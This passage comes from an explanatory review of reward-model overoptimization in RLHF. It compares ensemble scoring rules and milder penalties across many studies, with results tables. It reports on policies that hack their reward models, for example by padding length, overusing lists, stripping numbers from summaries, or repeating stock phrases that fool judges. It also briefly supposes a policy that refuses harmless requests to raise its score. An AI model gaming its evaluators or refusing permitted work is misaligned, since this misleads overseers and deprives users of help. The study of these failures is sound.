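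In another test, Dai and colleagues used GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, as the judge instead of the gold model. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each policy won against the starting model.

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Minimum rule | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| Dai and colleagues' method | 57.5% | 61.5% |

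The minimum rule avoided most of PPO's decline, but its policy ended up barely better than the starting model. The paper's own method, which penalizes unsupported tokens and leaves the scores of other answers unchanged, did about ten points better. Some of that gap may be because the minimum rule is too cautious, since larger improvements were evidently possible. But the test did not include the mean rule, so it's unclear how much of the gap came from taking the minimum. The win rates also appear to be based on only about 250 prompts. If so, the margin of error would be about six points, and neither PPO's decline nor the minimum rule's small gain could be clearly distinguished from noise.

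*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2025) indirectly compares all three rules, and the cautious rules did worse than averaging. Fu and Xue trained ensembles of four reward models with 1.1 billion parameters on human preference labels, then ran PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.01. Their method merges several specialized subnetworks into one reward model. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, judged answers from policies trained with two versions of this method against answers from policies trained with each ensemble. The table shows the merged model's wins minus its losses in percentage points, so a lower number means a stronger ensemble.

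| Ensemble rule | Against first version | Against second version |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rule | −5.3 | 4.4 |
| Variance penalty | 6.9 | 10.2 |
| Minimum rule | 17.4 | 16.8 |

The mean rule did best both times and the minimum rule did worst. Against the same opponents, the mean rule led the minimum rule by 12 to 23 points and the variance penalty by 6 to 12 points. These gaps would mean that caution substantially reduced answer quality, but the evidence is limited because the three ensembles were not compared directly with each other, the judge called 60% to 74% of comparisons ties, and its preferences may differ from people's.

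The experiments differ in too many ways to identify why Fu and Xue's ranking is the reverse of the one Coste and colleagues found. One possible reason is the source of the labels. Random label errors make the ensemble members' scores differ, so a penalty on disagreement removes some of the errors' effect. Human labels may contain more errors that every member learns, so that a conservative rule still reduces helpfulness but gives less protection.

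### New data and different evaluators

In all these experiments, the preference data stayed fixed while the policy trained. Developers can instead collect fresh comparisons of the latest policy's answers and retrain the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning implies that splitting the same total distance d into k such rounds adds βd log k to the final gold reward.

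Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and the same 7-billion-parameter gold model that Coste and colleagues used. Overoptimization shrank over the rounds, but a small amount remained after the fourth with every design. Two of the designs took the mean or the minimum of the reward models from successive rounds, and neither eliminated overoptimization even though these models differed in training data as well as seed. Training each new reward model on the preference data from all rounds so far brought the largest improvement.

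Using different model families doesn't make averaging safe either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on school mathematics problems, using as the reward the average judgement of four models from different developers, one of which was the model being trained. Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the average judgement kept improving. Because the problems have known answers, this result doesn't depend on a gold model. The experiment did not test a conservative rule for combining the judgements.

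### Limits of a simulated judge

Gold-reward experiments probably understate how many errors reward models share when they differ only in seed, because the label noise in these experiments is too simple. Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random, regardless of what the answers said. A person who is impressed by length or confidence makes the same kind of error repeatedly, and every reward model trained on that person's labels can learn it.

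Aouad and colleagues used more realistic noise, in which the chance of a wrong label depends on how close the two gold rewards are, following the Bradley–Terry formula. This reversed 33.6% of their labels, but mostly on pairs where the choice hardly mattered. Even this noise doesn't favour any particular style of answer.

The gold model is itself a reward model, and the experiment treats its scores as correct even when they are wrong. If it overrates long answers and the proxies learn to do the same, the experiment counts longer answers as an improvement. Gao and colleagues warn that results might not transfer to real judgements because reward models are substantially correlated with one another. They also note that the design omits the gap between what people label as good and what they actually want, as when a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a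 ball.

Sample outputs from Coste and colleagues' experiment show that answers can have serious flaws despite a good gold reward. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, which is about 14 miles south of downtown, the PPO policy trained on a single reward model kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. The policies trained with conservative rules repeated themselves much less, but one placed the airport 43 miles away and the other about 70 miles east of the city.

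These gold-reward experiments were also limited in size, with ensemble members of at most 2.7 billion parameters and policies of at most 7 billion. Coste and colleagues found that the benefit of ensembles persisted as the proxies grew from 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, but current leading models are far larger. A more capable policy might also find errors in the reward models that these policies could not, and Gao and colleagues caution that their curves may not hold if models begin to manipulate the reward deliberately.

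None of these experiments measured over-refusal, and their prompts were mostly ordinary instructions. If the gold model tended to score refusals above answers, a policy that refused more harmless requests could score higher.

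## Experiments with human preference data and the errors ensembles share

Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles on data labeled by people, whose errors are less random than simulated label noise. The ensembles reduced reward hacking, but several hacks remained.

The experiments covered three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that are consistent with the article. The reward models learned from human comparisons for the first two tasks, and from labels that record whether one text follows from another for the third. At each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), the team pretrained five language models from scratch that differed only in the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each of the five with five more seeds, which produced 25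 reward models per task and size.

This design allows two kinds of five-member ensemble. Each member of a separately pretrained ensemble comes from a different pretraining run. The members of a shared-pretraining ensemble start from the same pretrained model and differ only in fine-tuning seed, much like those in Coste and colleagues' ensembles.

Two models evaluated the results. One was a larger reward model trained on the same data as the ensembles, so it may have learned some of the same errors. The other was PaLM 2 Large, a general-purpose Google model that was not trained on the preference data and compared answers according to written instructions. People provided the training labels but did not rate the final answers.

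### Agreement on test data and disagreement after optimization

Reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate on familiar data, but their scores diverged on answers that one of them had selected. In one test, a reward model chose the best of 64 summaries, and the other models then scored its choices. Among the largest models, the model that made the selection gave its choices an average score of 2.88, compared with 0.67 for a random summary. Models from the same pretraining run gave those choices 2.63, and models from other runs gave them 2.35. The apparent improvement was therefore about a quarter smaller when separately pretrained models scored the choices, but only about a tenth smaller when the models shared the pretraining. The gap was no smaller for large models than for small ones.

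Two of the largest reward models picked the same summary out of 64 in 43% of cases if they shared a pretraining run and in 26% if they did not. Reinforcement learning also reduced the models' agreement on how to rank new summaries, especially when the KL penalty was light and the models had been pretrained separately. Preference data therefore leave much of a reward model's behaviour undetermined, and pretraining helps determine it.

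### The price of the minimum rule

The table shows how often the selected answer beat an answer from the starting model, according to the larger reward model. All the ensembles use the largest members.

| Rule and ensemble | Helpfulness, best of 32 | Reddit summaries, best of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, separate pretraining | 81.6% | 90.0% |
| Median, separate pretraining | 79.8% | 88.9% |
| Mean minus standard deviation, separate pretraining | 79.7% | 89.5% |
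| Minimum, separate pretraining | 79.2% | 88.3% |
| Mean, shared pretraining | 80.5% | 87.3% |
| Minimum, shared pretraining | 78.8% | 86.8% |
| Single reward model | 77.9% | 85.3% |

With separate pretraining, the minimum rule did better than a single model but worse than the mean rule. It lost 2.4 of the 3.7 points that the mean rule gained on helpfulness, and 1.7 of the 4.7 points on summaries. On helpfulness, the minimum over separately pretrained models also did worse than the mean over models with shared pretraining, which take much less compute to train.

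The loss may not come mainly from caution. The median isn't a conservative rule, yet it did worse than the mean by 1.8 points on helpfulness and 1.1 on summaries. One likely reason is that the mean of the five scores is less noisy, which makes it more reliable for picking the best answer. If the scores are independent draws from a normal distribution, the variance of their mean is 0.20 times that of one score, compared with 0.29 for the median and 0.45 for the minimum. The reward models' zero points may also still differ on new prompts despite the regularizer, which would affect how every rule in the table except the mean ranks answers.

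The minimum rule beat the mean in one comparison, with the smallest separately pretrained models on Reddit summaries. The minimum won 72.7% of the time, the mean 72.1% and the mean minus the standard deviation 73.1%. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that high variance may be a bigger problem for such weak models. On helpfulness, though, the mean beat the minimum at every size and with both kinds of ensemble. With the smallest models and shared pretraining, the minimum rule (72.5%) did no better than a single reward model (72.7%).

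PaLM 2 Large also preferred the ensembles' choices to those of single reward models on both tasks. Its preferences confirmed the advantage of separate pretraining for summaries, but the differences between ensembles on helpfulness were not statistically significant.

### Reinforcement learning and the remaining collapses

The published reinforcement learning tables cover the mean, the median and the mean minus the standard deviation. They omit the minimum rule, which Eisenstein and colleagues had found inferior overall, so they don't show how much taking the minimum during training reduces helpfulness.

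Subtracting the standard deviation made little difference with the largest separately pretrained models. At the lightest KL penalty, the deduction raised the evaluator's average reward from 2.65 to 2.69 on helpfulness and from 2.37 to 2.40 on summaries. With shared pretraining, it lowered the reward from 2.56 to 2.48 on helpfulness and from 2.36 to 2.17 on summaries. With single reward models, the reward was 2.25 on helpfulness and 1.73 on summaries. These comparisons fix the KL coefficient but not the policy's distance from the starting model, so a policy trained with the deduction may score lower partly because it moved less.

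The smallest reward models gave much worse results. The next table shows the evaluator's reward as the KL penalty becomes lighter.

| Reward used in training | Helpfulness, KL 0.05 | Helpfulness, KL 0.025 | Summaries, KL 0.03 | Summaries, KL 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.03 | −0.35 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
| Shared pretraining, mean | 1.50 | 0.04 | −0.46 | −1.31 |
| Shared pretraining, mean minus standard deviation | 1.59 | 0.24 | −0.39 | −1.19 |
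| Separate pretraining, mean | 1.75 | 1.22 | −0.34 | −0.82 |
| Separate pretraining, mean minus standard deviation | 1.70 | 0.64 | −0.25 | −0.96 |

Reward fell in every row when the penalty was relaxed. On summaries, policies trained with a single reward model or with an ensemble that shared pretraining ended up worse than policies held close to the starting model by a KL coefficient of 0.5, which scored about −0.96. Reward fell less on both tasks when the ensemble members were pretrained separately. Using the ensemble conservatively had no consistent effect. It helped slightly when the members shared their pretraining, but with separate pretraining and the lightest penalty it made the result worse, by 0.58 on helpfulness.

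With larger, separately pretrained models, the evaluator's reward did not fall in this way. However, win rates judged by PaLM 2 Large revealed more cases in which further training made answers worse. This suggests that the reward-model evaluator overrated some of the policies because it had learned from the same comparisons as the ensembles.

### Hacks that survived the ensemble

Eisenstein and colleagues also checked whether training had pushed the style of the policies' outputs far beyond anything in the preference data. They compared policies each trained on one of five separately pretrained reward models with a policy trained on the mean of the five models' scores.

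- On helpfulness, about 8% of the answers in the data were formatted as lists, whether annotators had preferred or rejected them. After training, the share was about 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length. Annotators had preferred slightly longer summaries, but nothing near this length. The longest passage copied word for word from the post also doubled.
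- News summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and lost many of their numbers. A summary that makes fewer specific claims has fewer chances to contradict the article. Ensembles improved little on single models in this task, probably because every member rewarded the same simple strategy.

The last of these hacks also reduces helpfulness, since someone reading the news may want the numbers. Averaging five reward models did not prevent this hack.

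Disagreement can be too small to prevent such hacks, even though it grows as answers become more unusual. Suppose five reward models have learned to add 0.9, 0.95, 1, 1.05 and 1.1 points for every extra hundred words, and the extra words are worthless. For an answer with 500 extra words, the bonuses range from 4.5 to 5.5, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.35. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean leaves a bonus of 4.65, and the minimum rule leaves 4.5. Both rules still reward almost all the padding because all five models wrongly reward length and disagree only about how much.

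Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensemble members tend to disagree about answers near the boundary between good and bad. But training can push the policy far from that boundary, into a region where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

The hack tests used only the mean rule, so they don't directly show that a conservative rule would fail. A conservative rule would probably fail for length and factuality, since every ensemble member encouraged those hacks. Lists are less clear, because the minimum rule might have reduced their use if the other two reward models didn't favour them.

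### How well disagreement predicts error

An earlier negative result had motivated separate pretraining. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) fine-tuned ensembles from a single pretrained model on human comparisons of summaries. Each member had its own randomly initialized final layer and its own resample of the data. If members disagree most on comparisons they haven't yet learned to judge, labeling those comparisons first should improve the ensemble fastest. With 4,096 labels, however, choosing comparisons by disagreement was no better than choosing them at random.

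To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained one model on all the human data and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on part of the data, with labels drawn from those predictions, and measured each ensemble's error. The rank correlation between error and disagreement among members was about 0.25 with three members and reached its maximum of 0.36 with 42. By their estimate, disagreement explained no more than 13% of the variation in error. Resampling the data made no significant difference.

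Gleave and Irving suspected that ensemble members fine-tuned from one model are too similar, and proposed training several separate language models. Eisenstein and colleagues did this and got better results, which supports that suspicion. Gleave and Irving found only a weak correlation between disagreement and error, but they measured it on existing summaries, not on the outputs of a policy trained to exploit the reward models. Disagreement could still expose some extreme hacks in those outputs.

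Afrin and Shihab prove that no refinement of the scoring rule can detect a fully shared error from the scores alone. Adding any pattern of differences between answers, such as a bonus for length, to true quality and subtracting it from every member's error leaves all the scores unchanged. The scores would therefore be the same whether length makes answers better or every member overrates it. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence, such as verified answers, or an assumption about the errors.

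Afrin and Shihab also compared scoring rules on 120 school mathematics problems, with five reward models choosing among 32 solutions to each. The minimum rule and a disagreement penalty each chose a correct solution for 13 problems, the mean for 12 and the best single model for 9. The solutions came from a very small language model that was right 3% of the time. So few solutions were correct that the experiment could not have detected a modest difference between the rules.

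### Why the simulated results were more favourable

Eisenstein and colleagues drew more negative conclusions than Coste and colleagues, who had used simulated labels. One reason is that Eisenstein's team also examined changes in style, which a gold reward can miss.

The source of the labels probably matters too. Averaging removes only the independent part of the error, as in the theorem of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, and random label noise may leave more of the error independent than human labels do. *Reusing Embeddings* (2025) gives this explanation some support. It reproduced the benefit of averaging ten members with 12,000 small reward models, but the benefit shrank when fewer than 5% of the labels were wrong.

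The ranking of the rules also fits this explanation, although the studies differ in many other ways. The mean did best in most of Eisenstein and colleagues' best-of-n comparisons and in Fu and Xue's experiments, and both studies used human preferences. The variance penalty did best when the labels were simulated and noisy.

### Varying the models, the data and the judges

Pretraining a model several times with different seeds is expensive, and most developers would find it easier to start from different existing models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that this adds diversity. When scoring single-word answers to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?", reward models built on Meta's Llama favoured words about achievement and freedom, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about love and relationships.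 The difference remained when both kinds were trained on the same preference data.

With this kind of diversity, a conservative rule that penalizes disagreement would lower the score of an answer that emphasizes freedom because the Gemma models give freedom less weight, even though neither weighting is necessarily wrong. The two kinds of model may also share weaknesses, such as favouring longer answers.

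Most recent measurements of shared error concern language models prompted to act as judges. These are not reward models trained on one dataset, but they show how much independence a change of developer brings. A standard formula converts the average correlation ρ between the errors of n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 2.6. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

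The minimum rule needs at least one judge to be right. All nine were wrong on 51 of Kohli's 1,000 questions, while independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared several ways of adding variety to a panel of judges. The main panel had ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompt styles each, and was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Changing only the training seed added very little variety. More capable judges were less independent. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Across a wider set of leading models, judges from different developers were about as correlated as judges from the same developer.

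Model family made more difference in *SynthAVE* (2026), where 21 judge configurations checked product data. The correlation between judges was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, but the whole panel was still equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges.

The most independent pairs in Hossain and colleagues' study combined a leading model with a weaker open-weight one, with an error correlation of just 0.07. Adding five weaker judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of a majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. This would be a poor way to build an ensemble for the minimum rule, though, because the weaker judges were right only 66% of the time. If their errors were independent, all five would favour the better answer in just 13% of comparisons, so a rule that lets any one of them block an answer would reject many good ones. Correlated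 errors would make unanimity more common but wouldn't remove the problem.

Training reward models on different data can expose errors that changing the seed can't. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) examined a reward model that preferred answers containing the keyword "AI" in 77% of matched pairs. Three techniques for making reward models more robust, including one that averages the weights of several models, did not remove the bias. Reward models that other developers had trained on other data mostly did not share it. However, Wolf and colleagues found that averaging reward models from successive rounds of data collection was no better than using the latest one. The minimum rule improved considerably when the reward models grew from 70 million to 160 million parameters, and it approached the result of training one model on all the data.

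Even very different judges can make the same errors if they share instructions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checked trained policies with three leading models from different developers, which marked answers against a written list of criteria. A criterion counted as met only if all three models agreed that it was, which is the minimum rule applied to yes-or-no marks. This panel can reveal answers that fool a weaker training judge, but it cannot reveal a fault in the criteria that all the judges use. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, describes a case in which training with a strong judge avoided the growing errors seen with a weak one. Even so, judges working without the criteria preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

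Verified answers supply the outside evidence that Afrin and Shihab's proof requires. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, a policy trained against four different models learned stock patterns of reasoning that most of the models endorsed even when the solution was wrong. A policy trained against a single judge learned to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Showing that judge the true answer on 1% of the training problems largely prevented the policy's accuracy from collapsing.

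## Training experiments with milder penalties

In most of the best-of-n comparisons on human preference data, taking the lowest score for each answer improved results less than averaging the scores did. Several teams concluded that judging each answer by its own worst case is too cautious, and they designed milder rules.

### A penalty on the policy's overall drift

AdvPO, the algorithm of Zhang, Ton and colleagues, needs only one reward model. The last layer of a reward model multiplies a list of features, the answer's embedding e, by a list of weights to produce the score. Those weights are reliable only for features that the preference data tested, so AdvPO measures an answer's uncertainty as

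b √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e)

where M is the sum of e eᵀ over all the answers in the preference data, plus a small constant, and b sets the size of the margin. If an embedding of length 1 points in a direction that n answers in the data shared, and no others had any part of, the uncertainty is about b/√n, the same form as the margin in the bandit example. The matrix M stays fixed during training, so the calculation adds little to the cost of scoring.

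The theorem behind this formula assumes an infinitely wide network. The formula can also understate uncertainty, because M counts how often a feature occurred in the data, not how often the compared answers differed in it. If both answers in every pair shared a feature, the formula would assign it low uncertainty even though the comparisons had not tested it.

AdvPO lets an adversary choose one set of weights for the whole policy. Let g be the average embedding of the policy's answers minus the average embedding of a set of reference answers. The worst weights within the margin reduce the policy's lead over the reference answers by b√(gᵀM⁻¹g), and the score of each answer becomes

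r̂(x, y) − b eᵀM⁻¹g / √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

The deduction is large for answers in the poorly tested direction the policy has drifted in. An unusual answer in an unrelated direction keeps its full score, and one in the opposite direction has its score raised. A per-answer penalty would lower the scores of all three kinds of answer.

The reference answers keep the objective from becoming too pessimistic. Without them, the adversary could penalize every feature of the policy's answers, including features that all good answers share. A policy whose answers resemble the reference answers on average receives no penalty. The reference answers help only if they are reasonably good.

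Zhang, Ton and colleagues first tested AdvPO with a 13-billion-parameter gold model, a 7-billion-parameter policy, 30% label noise and no KL penalty. Ordinary PPO overoptimized on both dialogue and Reddit summaries, while AdvPO kept a high gold reward and stayed closer to the starting model. AdvPO's uncertainty estimate rose as the learned score diverged from the gold reward. Disagreement among three smaller reward models didn't rise steadily on the summaries, and adding two more models didn't fix this.

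### How much the reference answers contributed

Zhang, Ton and colleagues then trained on human preferences and compared answers in pairs. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, once in each order, and three people voted whenever its judgments conflicted or it declared a tie. The table gives the percentages of prompts on which AdvPO won and lost, with ties left out.

| Opponent | Dialogue, won–lost | Summaries, won–lost |
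|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 31.0–20.0 | 75–18 |
| PPO with reference answers | 35.5–25.0 | 55–39 |
| Per-answer penalty, AdvPO's uncertainty | 36.0–24.5 | 67–30 |
| Per-answer penalty, three reward models | 43.0–30.5 | 77–20 |
| Per-answer penalty, five adapters | 65.5–19.0 | 84–16 |
| AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5–30.5 | 74–17 |

AdvPO won every comparison, but on summaries most of its advantage seems to come from the reference answers. The full method beat a version without reference answers by 57 points, the same as its lead over plain PPO, so the whole-policy worst case may have added nothing by itself. When PPO also had reference answers, AdvPO's lead shrank to 16 points, which is within the margin of error of about 19 points for 100 summaries.

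The table doesn't include a comparison in which the only difference is whether the penalty applies to the whole policy or to each answer. In an indirect comparison, the per-answer penalty looks better on summaries, where it lost to full AdvPO by 37 points, while AdvPO without reference answers lost to full AdvPO by 57. On dialogue the order is reversed and the gaps are smaller. There is therefore little experimental evidence that AdvPO succeeds because its whole-policy penalty is less conservative, the property given by the lemma.

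These results also don't show that per-answer caution is harmful. The per-answer penalty based on AdvPO's uncertainty estimates beat plain PPO by 50 to 30 on summaries and by 33.5 to 27.0 on dialogue, though the second gap is within the margin of error. The three-model ensemble did no better against AdvPO than plain PPO did, but its reward models had three billion parameters each, while plain PPO's had seven billion. The ensemble's result could therefore be due to weaker reward models rather than too much caution.

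### Mixing the worst score with a trusted one

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, kept the worst case but gave it only part of the weight. Their objective is

λ × nominal score + (1 − λ) × worst-case score

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary training on a single score, and setting it to 0 gives pure worst-case optimization. Yan and colleagues argue that pure worst-case optimization leads to mediocre performance in all situations. It also depends heavily on which reward functions the ensemble contains, and it leaves out the nominal score, which may be close to the truth.

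The scores come from five heads on a shared network. Each head outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and the nominal score is the mean from the head with the smallest standard deviation. Yan and colleagues treat a small standard deviation as a sign of confidence, but their training loss gives little reason to. Averaged over the random sampling, the loss for one answer is

(mean − target)² + (standard deviation)²

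so training shrinks the standard deviation for every answer, whether or not the mean is right. The targets also come from the predictions of a single reward model trained beforehand. Each head sees a different fifth of the data, but all five learn to imitate the same model, including its mistakes. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't fully prevent reward hacking when all the heads make similar errors.

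They trained Llama 3 8B with PPO at six values of λ and tested each resulting model on 15 benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and reasoning, scored by accuracy. The table gives the average scores. The starting model averaged 62.8%.

| λ | After 200 steps | After 800 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure worst case) | 63.1% | 64.0% |
| 0.2 | 63.1% | 64.0% |
| 0.4 | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| 0.6 | 63.6% | 63.9% |
| 0.8 | 63.2% | 63.7% |
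| 1 (nominal score only) | 62.8% | 63.0% |

After 800 steps, the pure worst case was within 0.1 points of the best mixture and matched or beat the nominal score on all 15 benchmarks, so the predicted mediocrity didn't appear. After 200 steps, it was half a point behind the best mixture, which would fit the idea that caution slows early progress. Some caution did better than none, but the exact amount made hardly any difference.

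These differences are small enough that repeated runs are needed to confirm them. On a further benchmark that tests emotional understanding, the paper reports the untrained model's score as 61.7 in one table and 64.9 in another, a gap as wide as the whole range of scores across λ after 800 steps. Tests with fixed answers are also weak evidence about whether open-ended answers, where mediocrity would matter most to users, became bland or less useful.

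### Whether low scores are safer than high ones

Yan and colleagues also claim that, over long training, scoring answers too low does less harm than scoring them too high. To test this, they trained one policy on the lowest of the five heads' scores and another on the highest. The policy trained on the lowest score did better on 12 of 16 benchmarks, worse on three, and the same on one. Training on the mean gave results between the two, and performance tended to decline late in training.

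This is some of the better evidence for using ensembles conservatively rather than just averaging the reward models' scores, though the 16 benchmarks are not independent. Three are rounds of the same adversarial test, and two other tests each appear in two versions.

The benefit has to come from which answers lose the most points. PPO responds only to differences between scores, so subtracting two points from every answer's score would change nothing. Yan and colleagues suggest that most prompts have many good answers, so a policy that misses one can find another, whereas overrating a bad answer teaches the policy to give it.

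For example, suppose a prompt has ten answers worth 1 and ten worth 0. If the reward model scores one good answer two points too low, the policy loses nothing because the highest-scoring answer is still a good one. If it scores one bad answer two points too high, the policy learns to give that answer and loses a full point. Now suppose only one of the 20 answers is worth 1. If the reward model scores that answer two points too low, the policy learns to give a bad answer and again loses a full point, so the two errors are equally harmful. The claim therefore doesn't hold for every prompt, and it is more plausible for open-ended requests than for questions with a single good answer.

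A second experiment replaced the scores with random numbers. After 200 steps, performance fell most with a single random score, less with the minimum of several, and least with a constant score of zero. Yan and colleagues explain that the minimum varies less than a single score and is therefore closer to a constant. That is true, but it isn't an argument for pessimism, because the maximum of five random scores has the same variance as the minimum. Their mean has less than half that variance, so by this reasoning averaging would be safer still.

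### Cheaper ensembles

Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared their two shared-network ensembles. In one, the three members share everything except their final layers. In the other, each member also has its own low-rank adapters, which are small trainable matrices that adjust a frozen network. The adapters worked poorly on a network that had not been trained to predict rewards, so the team first trained the whole network on part of the preference data.

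Both kinds of ensemble led to higher win rates than a single reward model on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares answers with those of an older model. On a benchmark of two-turn conversations, policies trained with the adapters scored 4.35 and those with shared layers 4.20, with standard errors of 0.10 to 0.12. With three similar members, subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation of their scores from the mean made no significant difference on AlpacaEval at any weight the team tried.

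*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* describes a training method meant to make the adapters disagree more. The method stacks the matrices of all five adapters into one. The rank of the stack, or its number of independent directions, ranges from that of a single adapter when all five are identical to five times that when they are fully independent. Because rank is hard to optimize, training instead increases the nuclear norm, the sum of the stack's singular values, relative to the overall size of its entries.

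The added diversity made the uncertainty more informative. With ordinary adapters, uncertainty rose quickly until the policy reached a KL divergence of about 50, after which it was little help in distinguishing good answers from those of overoptimized policies. With diverse adapters, uncertainty rose gradually throughout training.

In the summarization experiment, which used a simulated judge, training on the mean of the diverse ensemble still led to overoptimization. Subtracting the standard deviation prevented this and raised the gold reward. The learned reward was lower, but that is no loss if the gold reward is higher. The paper suggests that the penalty kept the policy from exploring unfamiliar answers, both good and bad, and warns that it may be too conservative about good answers close to the training data. The experiment compared only one penalty with none, so a lighter penalty might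 have done better still.

The penalty applies to uncertainty minus its running average, so an answer with average uncertainty loses nothing. The subtraction has little effect in practice because it shifts the scores of all answers by the same amount, so the rule is hardly milder than one without it.

Combining the reward models themselves takes less compute than either method. *WARM* (Ramé and colleagues, 2024) averages the weights of several reward models instead of their scores, which produces one model that takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. This is not a conservative method, because with a single model there is no disagreement to penalize. It also cannot be relied on to remove an error that all the originals share, as the keyword bias in *Alignment Tampering* showed.

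### Reward models that output a distribution

In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a single reward model, PURM, to output a bell curve of possible scores for each answer, with mean μ and standard deviation s. PURM predicts the chance that people prefer one answer to another by averaging the Bradley–Terry formula over both answers' curves. Narrower curves fit the data better when the model ranks a training pair correctly, and wider curves fit better when it ranks the pair wrongly, so mistakes on the training data increase s. This doesn't happen with the loss that Yan and colleagues used.

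PURM's penalty doesn't use s directly. It uses the average overlap between an answer's curve and the curves of many other answers, where the overlap of two curves is

√(2s₁s₂ / (s₁² + s₂²)) × e^(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(s₁² + s₂²)))

Sun and colleagues trained a separate 3-billion-parameter policy with each of several reward signals. GPT-4o mini compared each policy's answers with GPT-4o's throughout training. The table gives each policy's best win rate and the training step at which it occurred.

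| Reward used in training | Best win rate | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 49.1% | 640 |
| Mean of five | 47.0% | 896 |
| Variance penalty, weight 0.5 | 47.8% | 896 |
| Minimum of five | 50.3% | 896 |
| Yan and colleagues' method | 40.7% | 832 |
| PURM, penalty weight 10 | 54.7% | 960 |

The mean rule postponed the decline as long as the minimum rule did, so combining five models may have been enough to postpone it. The minimum rule's peak was 3.3 points higher, even though it was the worst of the three ensemble rules at ranking answers on a standard test of reward models. It ranked 82.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 84.8% for the mean rule and 82.9% for a single model. The rule that ranks existing answers best is evidently not always the best one to train on.

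Sun and colleagues also varied PURM's penalty weight. With no penalty, the policy performed about as well as one trained on an ordinary reward model. A weight of 10 gave the best results, while a weight of 50 was so high that the policy failed to learn a stable strategy.

However, PURM's penalty can favor answers with extreme scores, which are what a successful hack would produce. Suppose most answers have a mean score near 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With a penalty weight of 10, a typical answer overlaps almost completely with the others and loses about 10 points. An answer with a mean of 4 has an overlap of only 0.14 and loses 1.4 points, so its lead over the typical answer grows from 4 points to 12.6. An answer with a mean of −4 also loses only 1.4 points and ends up ahead of the typical one. Whether this happens in practice depends on how widely the means are spread compared with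 the standard deviations. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the overlap penalty did better than a penalty on s itself.

### Pessimism in place of the KL penalty

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, built the caution into a single reward model before training the policy. Their method, PET, takes an ordinary reward model and repeats three steps. A language model writes 64 answers to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. A reference model writes another answer. The reward model's weights then change to reduce

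(score of the winner − score of the reference answer) + β × loss on the preference data

The first part lowers the scores of the answers that currently score highest, and the second keeps the model consistent with the recorded preferences. An answer that scores highest only because of an error can lose that score with little effect on the loss, while lowering the score of an answer that the data support would increase the loss.

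Xu and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter policies to summarize Reddit posts and had a larger language model compare the results with human-written summaries.

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without | KL divergence with penalty | KL divergence without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% | 9.2 | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% | 11.6 | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward model collapsed, while training on the pessimistic one gave the best result in the table, so PET worked as a replacement for the KL penalty. Combining the two lowered measured quality by 4.8 points. Coste and colleagues, by contrast, found that their conservative ensembles needed a small KL penalty to stop overoptimization.

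PET's reward model still worked at a KL divergence of 114 from the starting model, far more than the roughly 3.2 that the usual formula gives for choosing the best of 64 answers. The two figures are not directly comparable, though, because only the first comes from reinforcement learning.

The gain over ordinary PPO with a KL penalty was small by the first measure (40.8% against 40.2%), but in a direct comparison the judge preferred PET's summaries 57.2% of the time. On a second task, writing positive film reviews, the true score is known, and PET reached 98.3, compared with 91.8 for ordinary PPO and 95.0 for DPO. But PET's average over two random seeds was 96.1, so the second run scored about 93.9, below DPO. Xu and colleagues didn't compare PET with any ensemble.

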